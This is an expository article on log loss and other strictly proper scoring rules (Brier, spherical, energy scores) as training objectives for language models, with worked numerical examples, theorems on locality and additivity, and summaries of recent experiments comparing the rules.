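# Log Loss and Other Proper Scoring Rules as Training Objectives for Language Models

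## What scoring rules are and how language models are trained on one

A scoring rule is a function that scores a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists, economists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to judge forecasts made by people and computer models. Developers of language models use one too, on a far larger scale. During training, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text, and the training software scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The negative of this score is the log loss.

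Log loss is one of many strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecast gets the best average score only if it matches the true probabilities. The best-known others are the Brier score and the spherical score, and a developer could in principle train a language model on either. Researchers disagree about whether this would change models much and whether the change would be an improvement. The choice could affect how models handle rare words, how confident they are and how often they make things up.

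### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI reports that its gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

The network takes the tokens so far, called the context, and computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the context is "She poured herself a cup of" and the vocabulary holds only *tea*, *coffee* and *water*. Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Softmax gives every token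 a probability above zero, however low its logit.

During training, the model makes this forecast at every position in a very large body of text, and the software scores each forecast against the actual token. If the text continues with *tea*, the log loss at that position is −log 0.6, or 0.51 with natural logarithms. If it continues with *water*, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The software averages the loss over many positions, adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this with the next batch of text, for trillions of tokens. Log loss has several other names because several fields arrived at it separately. The log scores of all the tokens in a text add up to the text's log-likelihood, and, as *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) explains, maximising that sum is the same as minimising what machine-learning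 researchers call cross-entropy.

This stage, known as pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text in ways typical of its corpus. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because the corpus also contains lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers, usually still with log loss, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses and its parameters are adjusted according to the reward for each response.

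The industry also uses log loss to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. As a first step, he published OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that was absent from the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from those figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

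### Proper and strictly proper rules

Write q for the true probabilities of the possible outcomes, p for the forecast, and S(p, i) for the score that the forecast earns when outcome i occurs. The expected score is the average over outcomes, each weighted by its true probability:

S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i)

A rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the truth, that is, if S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score than the truth. The regret, S(q, q) − S(p, q), is the expected score lost by forecasting p when the truth is q. Some writers treat lower scores as better, but the formulas here follow the older convention in which a higher score is better and a loss is minus the score.

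A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. For example, suppose a rule gives one point if the token with the highest forecast probability comes next, and zero otherwise. In the tea example, forecasting the true probabilities earns 0.6 points on average, and no forecast earns more, so the rule is proper. But forecasts of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) also earn 0.6, so it is not strictly proper. A model trained with this rule would learn which token is most likely, but there would be no reason to trust the probabilities it assigned.

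For text, q is the frequency with which each token would follow the context in the source that the corpus samples. Nobody observes q, because a long context occurs only once in the corpus, with one token after it. A scoring rule can still be used because it needs only the outcome. Averaged over enough outcomes, the scores approach the expected score, and under a strictly proper rule the forecast with the best expected score is q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also prove a converse, that a scoring rule that reliably identifies the true conditional probabilities, whatever they are, must be strictly proper.

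The idea came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that meteorologists graded by an arbitrary scheme could end up "hedging", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Brier proposed grading by squared error, so that a forecaster could not improve their score by stating anything but an unbiased estimate. Two years later Good (1952), in *Rational Decisions*, suggested the logarithm for the same purpose and noted a link with information theory. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956, and the spherical score came from psychology in the mid-1960s. By 1971 Leonard Savage was using such rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, defining a person's probability for an event as the number they would state if their pay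 depended on a proper rule.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published as a journal article in 2007) is the modern reference. Its central theorem, which tightens results by McCarthy and Savage, also gives a way to construct new rules. The construction starts with any function G of the probabilities whose graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, and a flat plane that touches the bowl from below at the forecast p. The score for outcome i is the plane's height at the corner where outcome i is certain, so the expected score is the plane's height at the true probabilities q. Because the plane lies below the bowl everywhere except where they touch, the expected score is highest when they touch at q, meaning that the forecast p equals q. The regret is the gap between the bowl and the plane at q. Every such bowl yields a strictly proper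 rule, so there are infinitely many of these rules.

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums up the effect of propriety as "honesty is the best policy". Honesty here means only that forecasters report the probabilities they actually hold. For a language model, those are probabilities of tokens, and a model can forecast perfectly how often people write something false.

### The three scores

The logarithmic score is the simplest to write down:

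S(p, i) = log pᵢ

Subtracting the expected score of p from that of q gives the regret, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The expected log loss is therefore the KL divergence plus the entropy of q, which is the average surprise that remains even for a perfect forecaster. Training can reduce only the KL divergence. In the tea example the entropy is 0.898, so no model can get a lower average loss on that sentence.

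The Brier score uses all the forecast probabilities, including those of tokens that did not occur:

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ²

This equals one minus the squared distance between the forecast and a vector with 1 at the outcome and 0 elsewhere. It runs from −1, for certainty in the wrong token, to 1, for certainty in the right one. Brier's original was the squared distance itself, a loss between 0 and 2. The proof that the score is strictly proper takes two lines, of which the first averages over outcomes and the second completes the square:

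S(p, q) = 2 Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ²

S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ² − Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The forecaster cannot change the first sum in the last line. The second sum is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so only the true distribution maximizes the expected score. The regret is the squared Euclidean distance between the forecast and the true distribution.

The spherical score divides the probability of the outcome by the length of the forecast vector:

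S(p, i) = pᵢ / |p|, where |p| = √(Σⱼ pⱼ²)

The expected value of the spherical score is Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ / |p|, which equals |q| cos θ, where θ is the angle between p and q. Cos θ is their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. The regret is |q|(1 − cos θ), which is zero only when p and q point the same way. Two probability vectors that point the same way must be equal, because the entries of each add up to 1, so the spherical score is strictly proper as well.

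To compare the three rules, suppose the true probabilities for the next word after "She poured herself a cup of" are 0.6 for *tea*, 0.3 for *coffee* and 0.1 for *water*. One forecast matches these probabilities, while another ranks the words correctly but is too sharp, at 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

| | Log, correct | Log, too sharp | Brier, correct | Brier, too sharp | Spherical, correct | Spherical, too sharp |
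|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if *tea* follows | −0.51 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Score if *coffee* follows | −1.20 | −2.53 | 0.14 | −0.66 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Score if *water* follows | −2.30 | −3.91 | −0.26 | −0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Expected score | −0.898 | −1.212 | 0.460 | 0.315 | 0.678 | 0.626 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.314 | 0 | 0.145 | 0 | 0.052 |

The sharp forecast does better under all three rules whenever *tea* follows, which is most of the time. It does worse on average because its poorer scores on the other two tokens outweigh those gains. Propriety concerns average scores, and a single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better.

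The units of a scoring rule are arbitrary, so the bottom row does not show that log loss is six times as severe as the spherical score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best forecast. We can still compare rules by the relative size of their penalties for different mistakes, such as how much more a rule takes off for an error on *water* than for an error on *tea*.

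### Why not score the probability itself

The model should give high probability to what happens, so why not use that probability as the score, instead of a formula with logarithms or squares?

Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, S(p, i) = pᵢ, rewards exaggeration. The expected score is Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ, an average of the true probabilities weighted by the forecast, so it is highest when the forecaster puts all the weight on the most likely outcome. In the example, the correct forecast scores 0.46, the too-sharp one scores 0.566, and a forecast of certainty in *tea* scores 0.6. A model trained to the optimum of this score would always write *tea* and never *coffee*, even though *coffee* is right in three cases out of ten. Gneiting and Raftery show the same failure for continuous quantities, where a forecaster who believes in a bell curve scores better by reporting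 a narrow uniform distribution around its peak.

Other scores have the same problem. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, with more than two outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) restates this result. Fine-tuning losses that replace the logarithm with another function of the target token's probability, which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) writes in general form as f(p), are therefore not proper. The Brier and spherical scores stay proper by also using the probabilities given to the other outcomes. Both start from pᵢ, which the Brier score corrects by subtraction and the spherical score by division. The correction grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated, and this cancels the gain from exaggerating.

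### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. We can check this for a base model by collecting all the places where it gave some token a probability near 0.7 and seeing whether that token came next in about 70% of them.

Brier ran an early check of this kind on 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more common when they were high, but the highest ones greatly overstated the chance of rain, and Brier advised adjusting them.

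A language model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, for example if it ignores the context and gives every token its overall frequency in the corpus. A forecast also has to be sharp, meaning concentrated on few outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, and proper scores reward both. Brier's paper gives an example with ten forecasts and three days of rain. Forecasting 30% every day would have been calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

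Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the average of any proper score splits into parts for the uncertainty of the events, how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely cases, and calibration. A model can therefore have a better log loss than another model but worse calibration, if it separates cases better by enough to compensate. The optimum of any strictly proper rule is to forecast the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but real models fall short of that optimum, so a good score does not guarantee good calibration.

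### Scoring text one token at a time

The Brier and spherical scores are impractical for whole texts because both require a sum over all possible outcomes. The number of possible texts of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length in tokens. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, there are about 10⁵³ strings of just ten tokens, too many for any computer to add up the squares of their probabilities. The logarithmic score doesn't need this sum, and for a long time it was the only scoring rule in wide use for generating text.

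Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, found a simple way out, which is to score each next-token forecast separately and add up the results. For a text x₁, x₂, … the Brier loss becomes

L = −Σₜ [ 2p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − Σᵥ p(v | x₍<t₎)² ]

where x₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t and v runs over the vocabulary. The spherical loss has the same shape, with p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) divided by the length of the forecast vector inside the brackets. The inner sum now has some 200,000 terms, and the softmax has already computed all of them, so the extra cost is small.

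Scoring each token separately should still lead the model to the true distribution over whole texts. The rule is strictly proper at each position, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's forecast equals the true distribution of the next token given the context. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so if every factor is right, the product is right too. Shao and colleagues used the method to train translation and summarisation models, and to fine-tune two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) has since applied squared scoring to language flows, which are text generators that work in a continuous space.

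The argument has two limits. The first applies to log loss and the other rules alike: the contexts in the loss come from real text, so the guarantee does not cover what the model does after it has written something no person would have written. The second applies to Brier loss but not to log loss. The log scores of tokens add up to the log score of the whole text, but the token-by-token Brier loss is not the Brier loss of the whole text. These two Brier losses have the same optimum, but they can rank imperfect models differently.

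### Four views on the choice

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real-world events with five proper rules and got models that differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. These differences count against the view that any strictly proper rule will do because all of them have the same optimum. Defenders of log loss say it suits text best because it needs only the probability of the token that occurred, and the losses on a document's tokens add up exactly to the loss on the whole document. Critics say it gives unlikely tokens too much weight, since the loss on a single token has no upper limit and a model may use capacity on typos and noise. Others think this debate is about the wrong stage of training, and that whether an assistant is honest depends on what developers score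 after pretraining.

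## The view that any strictly proper rule will do

There is a simple argument that the choice of rule does not matter, because all strictly proper rules have the same optimum, the true distribution of the next token. Suppose a model can represent the true distribution in every context, the corpus is large enough for average scores to match expected ones, and training finds the best parameters. Any strictly proper rule then leads to the same probabilities, so a developer could choose one to save compute or out of habit without affecting the model's output.

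No real model meets these conditions exactly. Defenders of the view can answer that large models come close, and that a forecast nearly optimal under one rule should be nearly optimal under the others.

A theorem supports this view for models with a low log loss. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) proves that a model's regret under any rule in a broad class is at most a constant times its regret under log loss. In the picture of the bowl and the plane, a more sharply curved bowl means a larger regret, and the bowl for log loss curves at least as sharply as the others in the class after rescaling by a constant. For the Brier score, the constant can be 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared distance between two distributions is never more than their KL divergence in natural logarithms, so a model whose log loss is within 0.01 of the minimum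 has a Brier regret of at most 0.01.

A small Brier regret does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.001, and a model gives it one in a billion and adds the difference to a token whose true probability is 0.5. The Brier regret is 0.000002, while the KL divergence is 0.0128, over six thousand times as large. The KL divergence grows without limit as the forecast for the rare token approaches zero.

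### A Brier score from samples alone

Some of the practical evidence comes from models for which nobody can compute log loss. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compress each run of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and train a model to predict the next vector. Shao also led the earlier work on training with the Brier score token by token. Predicting four tokens at once takes fewer steps, but the model cannot use a softmax because there is no finite list of possible vectors. It can produce samples but cannot compute the probability of each one, so researchers cannot use perplexity to measure its quality.

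The Brier score gets around this, because the sum of squares in its formula is the probability that two independent samples from the model are identical. To estimate the score, draw two samples x₁ and x₂ and count their matches with the actual outcome y and with each other:

1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives the correct forecast from the tea example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and *tea* follows. The estimate is 1 if at least one of the two samples is *tea*, which happens 84% of the time. It is −1 if both are *coffee* or both are *water*, which happens 10% of the time, and 0 in the remaining 6%. The average is 0.74, which equals the Brier score of that forecast. The estimate from a single pair of samples is very noisy, but the errors average out over many positions.

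Shao and colleagues also score runs of two, three and four tokens as single outcomes. Their measure, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the four scores, multiplied by 100. Even good models score low because long runs seldom match exactly. One small model scored 21.8 on single tokens and 1.25 on runs of four, for a BrierLM of 4.70.

BrierLM also works for ordinary language models, so Shao and colleagues computed it alongside log loss throughout the training of their baseline models. The Pearson correlation between the two was −0.966, where −1 is a perfect straight line. The rank correlation was −0.991, so ranking the checkpoints by either measure would give almost the same order. The correlations are negative because a better model has a lower log loss but a higher BrierLM.

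But all of those checkpoints were trained with log loss. Some were larger or were trained on more text than others, and a model that improves overall improves on any sensible measure. The inequality above also makes a correlation likely, since a model that approaches the minimum of log loss must also approach the optimum of the Brier score. A correlation among models trained on log loss can't show what a model trained on the Brier score would be like.

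### Training with an energy score

The vector-predicting models themselves are a better test, because they learned to predict without log loss. Shao and colleagues trained them from scratch with the energy score, a strictly proper rule for continuous outcomes that also needs only samples:

S(P, y) = E‖x′ − x″‖^α − 2E‖x − y‖^α

Here x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model's distribution P, y is the actual vector, and α is usually 1. The second term penalises samples that are far from the actual vector. On its own it would reward overconfidence, since the model would do best by placing every sample at one central point. The first term corrects this by rewarding samples that differ from each other. In training, the software estimates both terms from eight samples at each step.

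After training on about 230 billion tokens, the largest of these models, with 1.82 billion parameters, had a BrierLM of 8.53. An ordinary model with 849 million parameters, trained with log loss, reached 8.98 and took about 15% more computation to train. So a language model can learn well from a rule other than log loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, though, because the two models also differ in design. When each vector stood for one token instead of four, the new design did worse than an ordinary model and used more computation. Shao and colleagues also still used log loss to train the component that converts tokens to vectors and back.

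Their test of the exponent α is more informative. The energy score is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2. At exactly 2 it is still proper, but not strictly proper. It simplifies to −2‖μ − y‖², where μ is the average of the model's samples, so any distribution with the right average is optimal.

| α | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
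| BrierLM | training failed | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.46 | 4.30 | 0 |

The collapse at 2 supports the theory, since the rule has many optima there and doesn't favor the correct one. The failure at 0.75 counts against the idea that strict propriety is enough. That version has the same optimum as the successful ones, but its gradients exploded and the model never reached it. The four successful versions also reached somewhat different scores after equal training.

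### Two rules, one starting point

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, from November 2026, comes closer to changing the rule alone. A language flow starts with random noise at every position in a text and removes it over many steps, until the vector at each position settles on a token. The network forecasts every token at each step, and these forecasts can be scored with either log loss or the Brier score. The paper starts from two flows already trained with log loss, one on web pages (OpenWebText) and one on news (the One Billion Word Benchmark). It trains copies of each on about 614 million more tokens, using either log loss or the Brier score. The figures are averages over three runs.

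| | Web, Brier | Web, log loss | News, Brier | News, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of generated text | 34.87 | 53.59 | 80.08 | 89.87 |
| Perplexity on held-out text | 41.62 | 38.39 | 55.45 | 46.36 |
| Repeated four-token runs | 9.75% | 5.09% | 0.18% | 0.20% |

The first row measures how hard the flows' own text was for another model, GPT-2 Large, to predict, so lower is better. The Brier copies did much better, but repetitive text is also easy to predict, and on web pages they repeated themselves nearly twice as often as the log-loss copies. The second row is an upper bound on the flows' perplexity on real text, and the log-loss copies did better on both corpora. With a cruder calculation of the bound, the Brier copies did slightly better on web pages (27.22 against 28.29) but still worse on news.

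These copies started from the same parameters and received the same amount of further training, yet they differed enough that their ranking depended on the measure. If any strictly proper rule would do, they should have stayed close together. The experiment covers only a short final stage of training, so it doesn't show how much models trained from scratch under different rules would differ.

### Models that cannot reach the optimum

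Strictly proper rules share one optimum but can still produce different models. A model that can't reach the optimum will have some error, and which error is smallest depends on the rule.

A deliberately crude model shows the effect. Suppose the true probabilities for the next word are 0.80 for *tea*, 0.05 for *coffee* and 0.15 for *water*, but the model's forecasts must fall by a constant factor from *tea* to *coffee* and again from *coffee* to *water*. It can't express the truth, in which *water* is more likely than *coffee*. The best it can do depends on the rule:

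| | *tea* | *coffee* | *water* | Log loss | Squared distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.613 | 0 |
| Best by log loss | 0.716 | 0.218 | 0.066 | 0.751 | 0.042 |
| Best by Brier score | 0.832 | 0.143 | 0.025 | 0.800 | 0.025 |

Training with log loss lowers the model's probability for *tea* to keep its probability for *water* from falling too low. Training with the Brier score keeps the probability for *tea* closer to its true value but leaves *water* at a sixth of its true probability. More data would not make the two forecasts agree, because the model cannot match the true distribution.

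Some limits on a model don't change which forecast is best under different strictly proper rules. For example, if a model can't tell two contexts apart, its best forecast for both under any such rule is the average of their true distributions, weighted by how often each context occurs. The best forecasts do depend on the rule when a limit restricts the shape of the forecasts or ties together the forecasts for different contexts. Language models have the second kind of limit because one set of parameters produces the forecasts for every context.

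Zucchet and Linderman (2026) varied such a limit in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities, and their toy student was a single layer of weights shared by all contexts. They trained it to minimise either the KL divergence from teacher to student (forward KL), which is the regret of log loss, or the reverse KL, which a developer can't use on raw text because it requires the teacher's probabilities. When there were few enough contexts for the student to learn them all, the two objectives produced students with almost the same entropy. When there were too many, forward KL produced students whose probabilities were more spread out than the teacher's, while reverse KL usually produced sharper ones.

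Experiments with proper rules fit this pattern fairly well. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, trained small classifiers with log loss and with a weighted form of squared error. On clean images of handwritten digits, accuracy was similar, at 96.3% with log loss and 96.7% with squared error. When Sarkar changed 40% of the training labels to the next digit up, accuracy fell to 69.8% and 73.4%, but this wider gap is only weak evidence of a difference because the five runs varied by several points. Of the five models in the forecasting experiment of Turtel and colleagues, the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score. Differences in overall accuracy were smaller.

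### Small errors near the optimum

A last defence of the view is that good models are so close to the truth that the rules no longer disagree. There is a classical result of this sort, which Zucchet and Linderman apply to language models. It concerns f-divergences, measures of the difference between two distributions that depend on the ratios of their probabilities:

D(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0, and different choices of f give the KL divergence in either direction and many other measures. When p is close to q, all smooth f-divergences have the same gradient to first order, up to a constant factor. A student that starts near its teacher and can match it would therefore learn the same way under any of them.

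Among strictly proper rules, the result covers only log loss, so it does not extend to the Brier score. The regret of a proper rule is a Bregman divergence, and *Information Measures* (2014) proves that the KL divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence.

We can see the difference by writing the forecast as the truth plus a small error, pᵢ = qᵢ + dᵢ. The KL divergence is −Σᵢ qᵢ log(1 + dᵢ/qᵢ). For small x, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, which gives

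KL ≈ −Σᵢ dᵢ + ½ Σᵢ dᵢ²/qᵢ

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the errors add up to zero and the first sum vanishes. The two regrets are then

log loss: ½ Σᵢ dᵢ²/qᵢ (approximately)

Brier score: Σᵢ dᵢ² (exactly)

Unlike the Brier score, log loss divides each squared error by the token's true probability. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and a model overestimates one's probability by 0.001 and underestimates the other's by 0.001. The table shows the regret in millionths.

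| True probability of each token | Brier regret | Log regret, approximate | Log regret, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 500 | 575 |

The Brier score penalizes the mistake equally in every row, while log loss penalizes it 40 times as much for tokens with a probability of 0.01 as for tokens with a probability of 0.4. Multiplying either rule by a constant can't remove this difference, because the ratio between their penalties changes from row to row. The spherical score is closer to the Brier score because it doesn't weight errors separately by each token's rarity. Its regret is about |d⊥|²/(2|q|), where d⊥ is the part of the error at right angles to q.

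Zucchet and Linderman point out that the approximation also requires the error on every token to be small relative to that token's true probability, which a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee. If a token has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it a hundredth of that, the divergence rises by less than four millionths, yet the forecast for that token is far outside the range where the approximation holds. So even f-divergences can move a good model's probabilities for its rarest tokens in different directions.

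How much the choice of rule matters depends on the task. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, an error of d in the forecast adds about d²/(2q(1 − q)) to the expected log loss and 2d² to the expected Brier score. While q is between 20% and 80%, the ratio of the two stays between 1 and about 1.6, so the rules are nearly interchangeable for small errors. This may partly explain why Turtel and colleagues' forecasters differed little in accuracy. The rules differ far more in next-token prediction. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, nearly all have tiny probabilities in any given context, and log loss gives a squared error on a token with a probability of 0.0001 five thousand times the weight of the same error on a token with a probability of 0.5.

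## The view that log loss is the right rule for text

Defenders of log loss agree that the choice of rule matters, and they think developers chose well. They argue partly from the nature of text, which has an enormous number of possible outcomes, each built up one token at a time. They also have a practical argument about the start of training, when the network gives nearly every correct token a low probability. With a softmax output, log loss produces a large gradient in these cases, while the Brier and spherical scores produce almost none.

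### A rule that looks only at what happened

Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability, which can produce odd grades on single outcomes. Suppose *tea* follows "She poured herself a cup of", and compare a forecast of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for *tea*, *coffee* and *water* with one of (0.52, 0.48, 0). The second forecast gives *tea* more probability and has the better log score, −0.654 against −0.693. But its Brier score is worse, 0.539 against 0.625, because all the remaining probability is on one wrong word. People who favor locality see no reason why the division of probability among things that didn't happen should affect the grade.

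Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that this requirement leaves almost no choice. With three or more possible outcomes, any smooth rule that is both strictly proper and local has the form

S(p, i) = A log pᵢ + B(i)

where A is a positive constant and B(i) depends only on the outcome, so the rule is the logarithmic score in all but units. Bernardo's subject was the design of experiments. Scientists seldom know in advance how useful their results will be, and the theorem gave them a reason to choose the experiment with the highest expected information.

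The proof is short. Write the local score for outcome i as sᵢ(pᵢ). The forecaster chooses p to maximise Σᵢ qᵢsᵢ(pᵢ), with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome i to outcome j can't change the expected score, or the forecaster would gain by moving it one way or the other. Propriety puts the maximum at p = q, so for every q

qᵢ sᵢ′(qᵢ) = qⱼ sⱼ′(qⱼ)

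If we hold qᵢ fixed and vary qⱼ, adjusting the probability of a third outcome to keep the total at 1, the left side stays the same, so the right side must too. Therefore x sⱼ′(x) equals the same constant A for every x, so sⱼ′(x) = A/x, and integrating gives sⱼ(x) = A log x plus a constant.

The theorem does not hold when there are only two outcomes. The probability of "yes" then determines the probability of "no", so every rule for a yes-or-no question is local. The five rules that Turtel and colleagues compared on yes-or-no forecasts were therefore all local, and locality gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic rule for such forecasts.

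The theorem is older than its usual name suggests. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) credits a version from 1966 to Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill, and shows that it holds without assuming that the rule is differentiable. The theorem does need the strict meaning of "local". *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* finds many other proper rules when the score can also depend on the probabilities of a few neighboring outcomes. These rules work even if the forecaster knows the probabilities only up to a common factor, which is useful for some statistical models but not for a language model whose softmax already makes the probabilities add up to 1.

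In a blog post also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, an admirer of the theorem finds locality reasonable but harder to justify than propriety. For whole texts, the justification is practical, since the Brier and spherical scores need a sum over every possible text.

Estimating that sum from samples, as BrierLM does for runs of up to four tokens, doesn't work for long texts. If a model's average loss is 2 per token, a typical text of 100 tokens has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Two samples from the model would almost never match each other or the real text, so the estimate would almost always be zero. Even the exact score would help little, because both parts of the Brier formula are very close to zero for any model that spreads its probability over many texts.

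Locality is therefore a strong argument for log loss if the developer scores whole texts, but a weaker one if the developer scores each token separately, as Shao and colleagues did. In that case, defenders of log loss have to explain what is wrong with adding up Brier scores token by token.

### Losses that add up over a text

The logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum:

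log p(x₁x₂) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)

Training on tokens with log loss is therefore the same as training on whole texts. This is not true of the Brier score. Suppose, for example, that two-word texts begin with *hot* 80% of the time and *iced* 20% of the time, followed by *tea* or *coffee* with equal probability. Model A gives the correct probabilities, except that after *iced* it gives *tea* 0.9 and *coffee* 0.1. For the text *iced coffee*, its log loss is 1.61 for *iced* plus 2.30 for *coffee*, or 3.91. It gives the whole text a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and −log 0.02 is also 3.91. Its Brier scores for the two words are −0.28 and −0.62, which add up to −0.90, but its Brier score over the four possible texts is −0.31.

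The difference can change which model is better. Model B is right except after *hot*, where it gives *tea* 0.65 and *coffee* 0.35. The table shows how much each model's average loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast.

| Regret | Model A, wrong after *iced* | Model B, wrong after *hot* | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, by token or whole text | 0.102 | 0.038 | B |
| Brier, token by token | 0.064 | 0.036 | B |
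| Brier, whole text | 0.013 | 0.029 | A |

Scoring token by token weights the squared error after *iced* by the probability of that word, 0.2, while scoring the whole text weights it by the square of that probability, 0.04. In a long text, the probability of the words so far soon becomes very small, so a whole-text Brier score would give almost no weight to mistakes after the opening words. This would make it a poor training objective even if it were possible to use.

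The token-by-token Brier score avoids this problem, but its total depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose one tokenizer has a single token for *teapot*, with a probability of 0.05, and another splits it into *tea*, with a probability of 0.1, and *pot*, with a probability of 0.5 after *tea*. The log loss is 3.00 either way. The Brier score changes because the second tokenizer requires adding two scores for the same word, each with its own sum of squares. Changing the tokenizer therefore changes the weight that training with the Brier score gives to the same mistakes. With log loss, developers can also compare models with different tokenizers by dividing each model's total loss on a text by the text's length in characters.

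If a scoring rule is continuous, depends only on the probability of the outcome, and scores a text as the sum of its tokens' scores, it must be logarithmic, even if we don't require it to be proper. This is because the only continuous functions that satisfy f(ab) = f(a) + f(b) are multiples of the logarithm.

The token-by-token Brier score still isn't a bad objective. It is strictly proper, and it sensibly weights mistakes by how often their contexts occur. But its total has no meaning for the text as a whole, while total log loss has two well-known meanings.

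### Code length and betting

One is the length of a compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how arithmetic coding turns any language model into a lossless compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the original tea example, *tea* gets 0 to 0.6, *coffee* 0.6 to 0.9 and *water* 0.9 to 1. If *coffee* comes next, the encoder keeps the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 and divides it the same way for the following token. When the text ends, the width of the remaining interval equals the model's probability for the whole text, and the encoder stores a binary fraction that identifies that interval. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every token.

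Narrower intervals need more binary digits, one for each halving of the width. The file is therefore within two bits of −log₂ p(x), the text's log loss with logarithms to base 2. *Tea* takes 0.74 bits and *water* takes 3.32. Regret here is the extra length caused by using the wrong probabilities. The too-sharp forecast in the tea example, with its regret of 0.314, would add about 0.45 bits each time.

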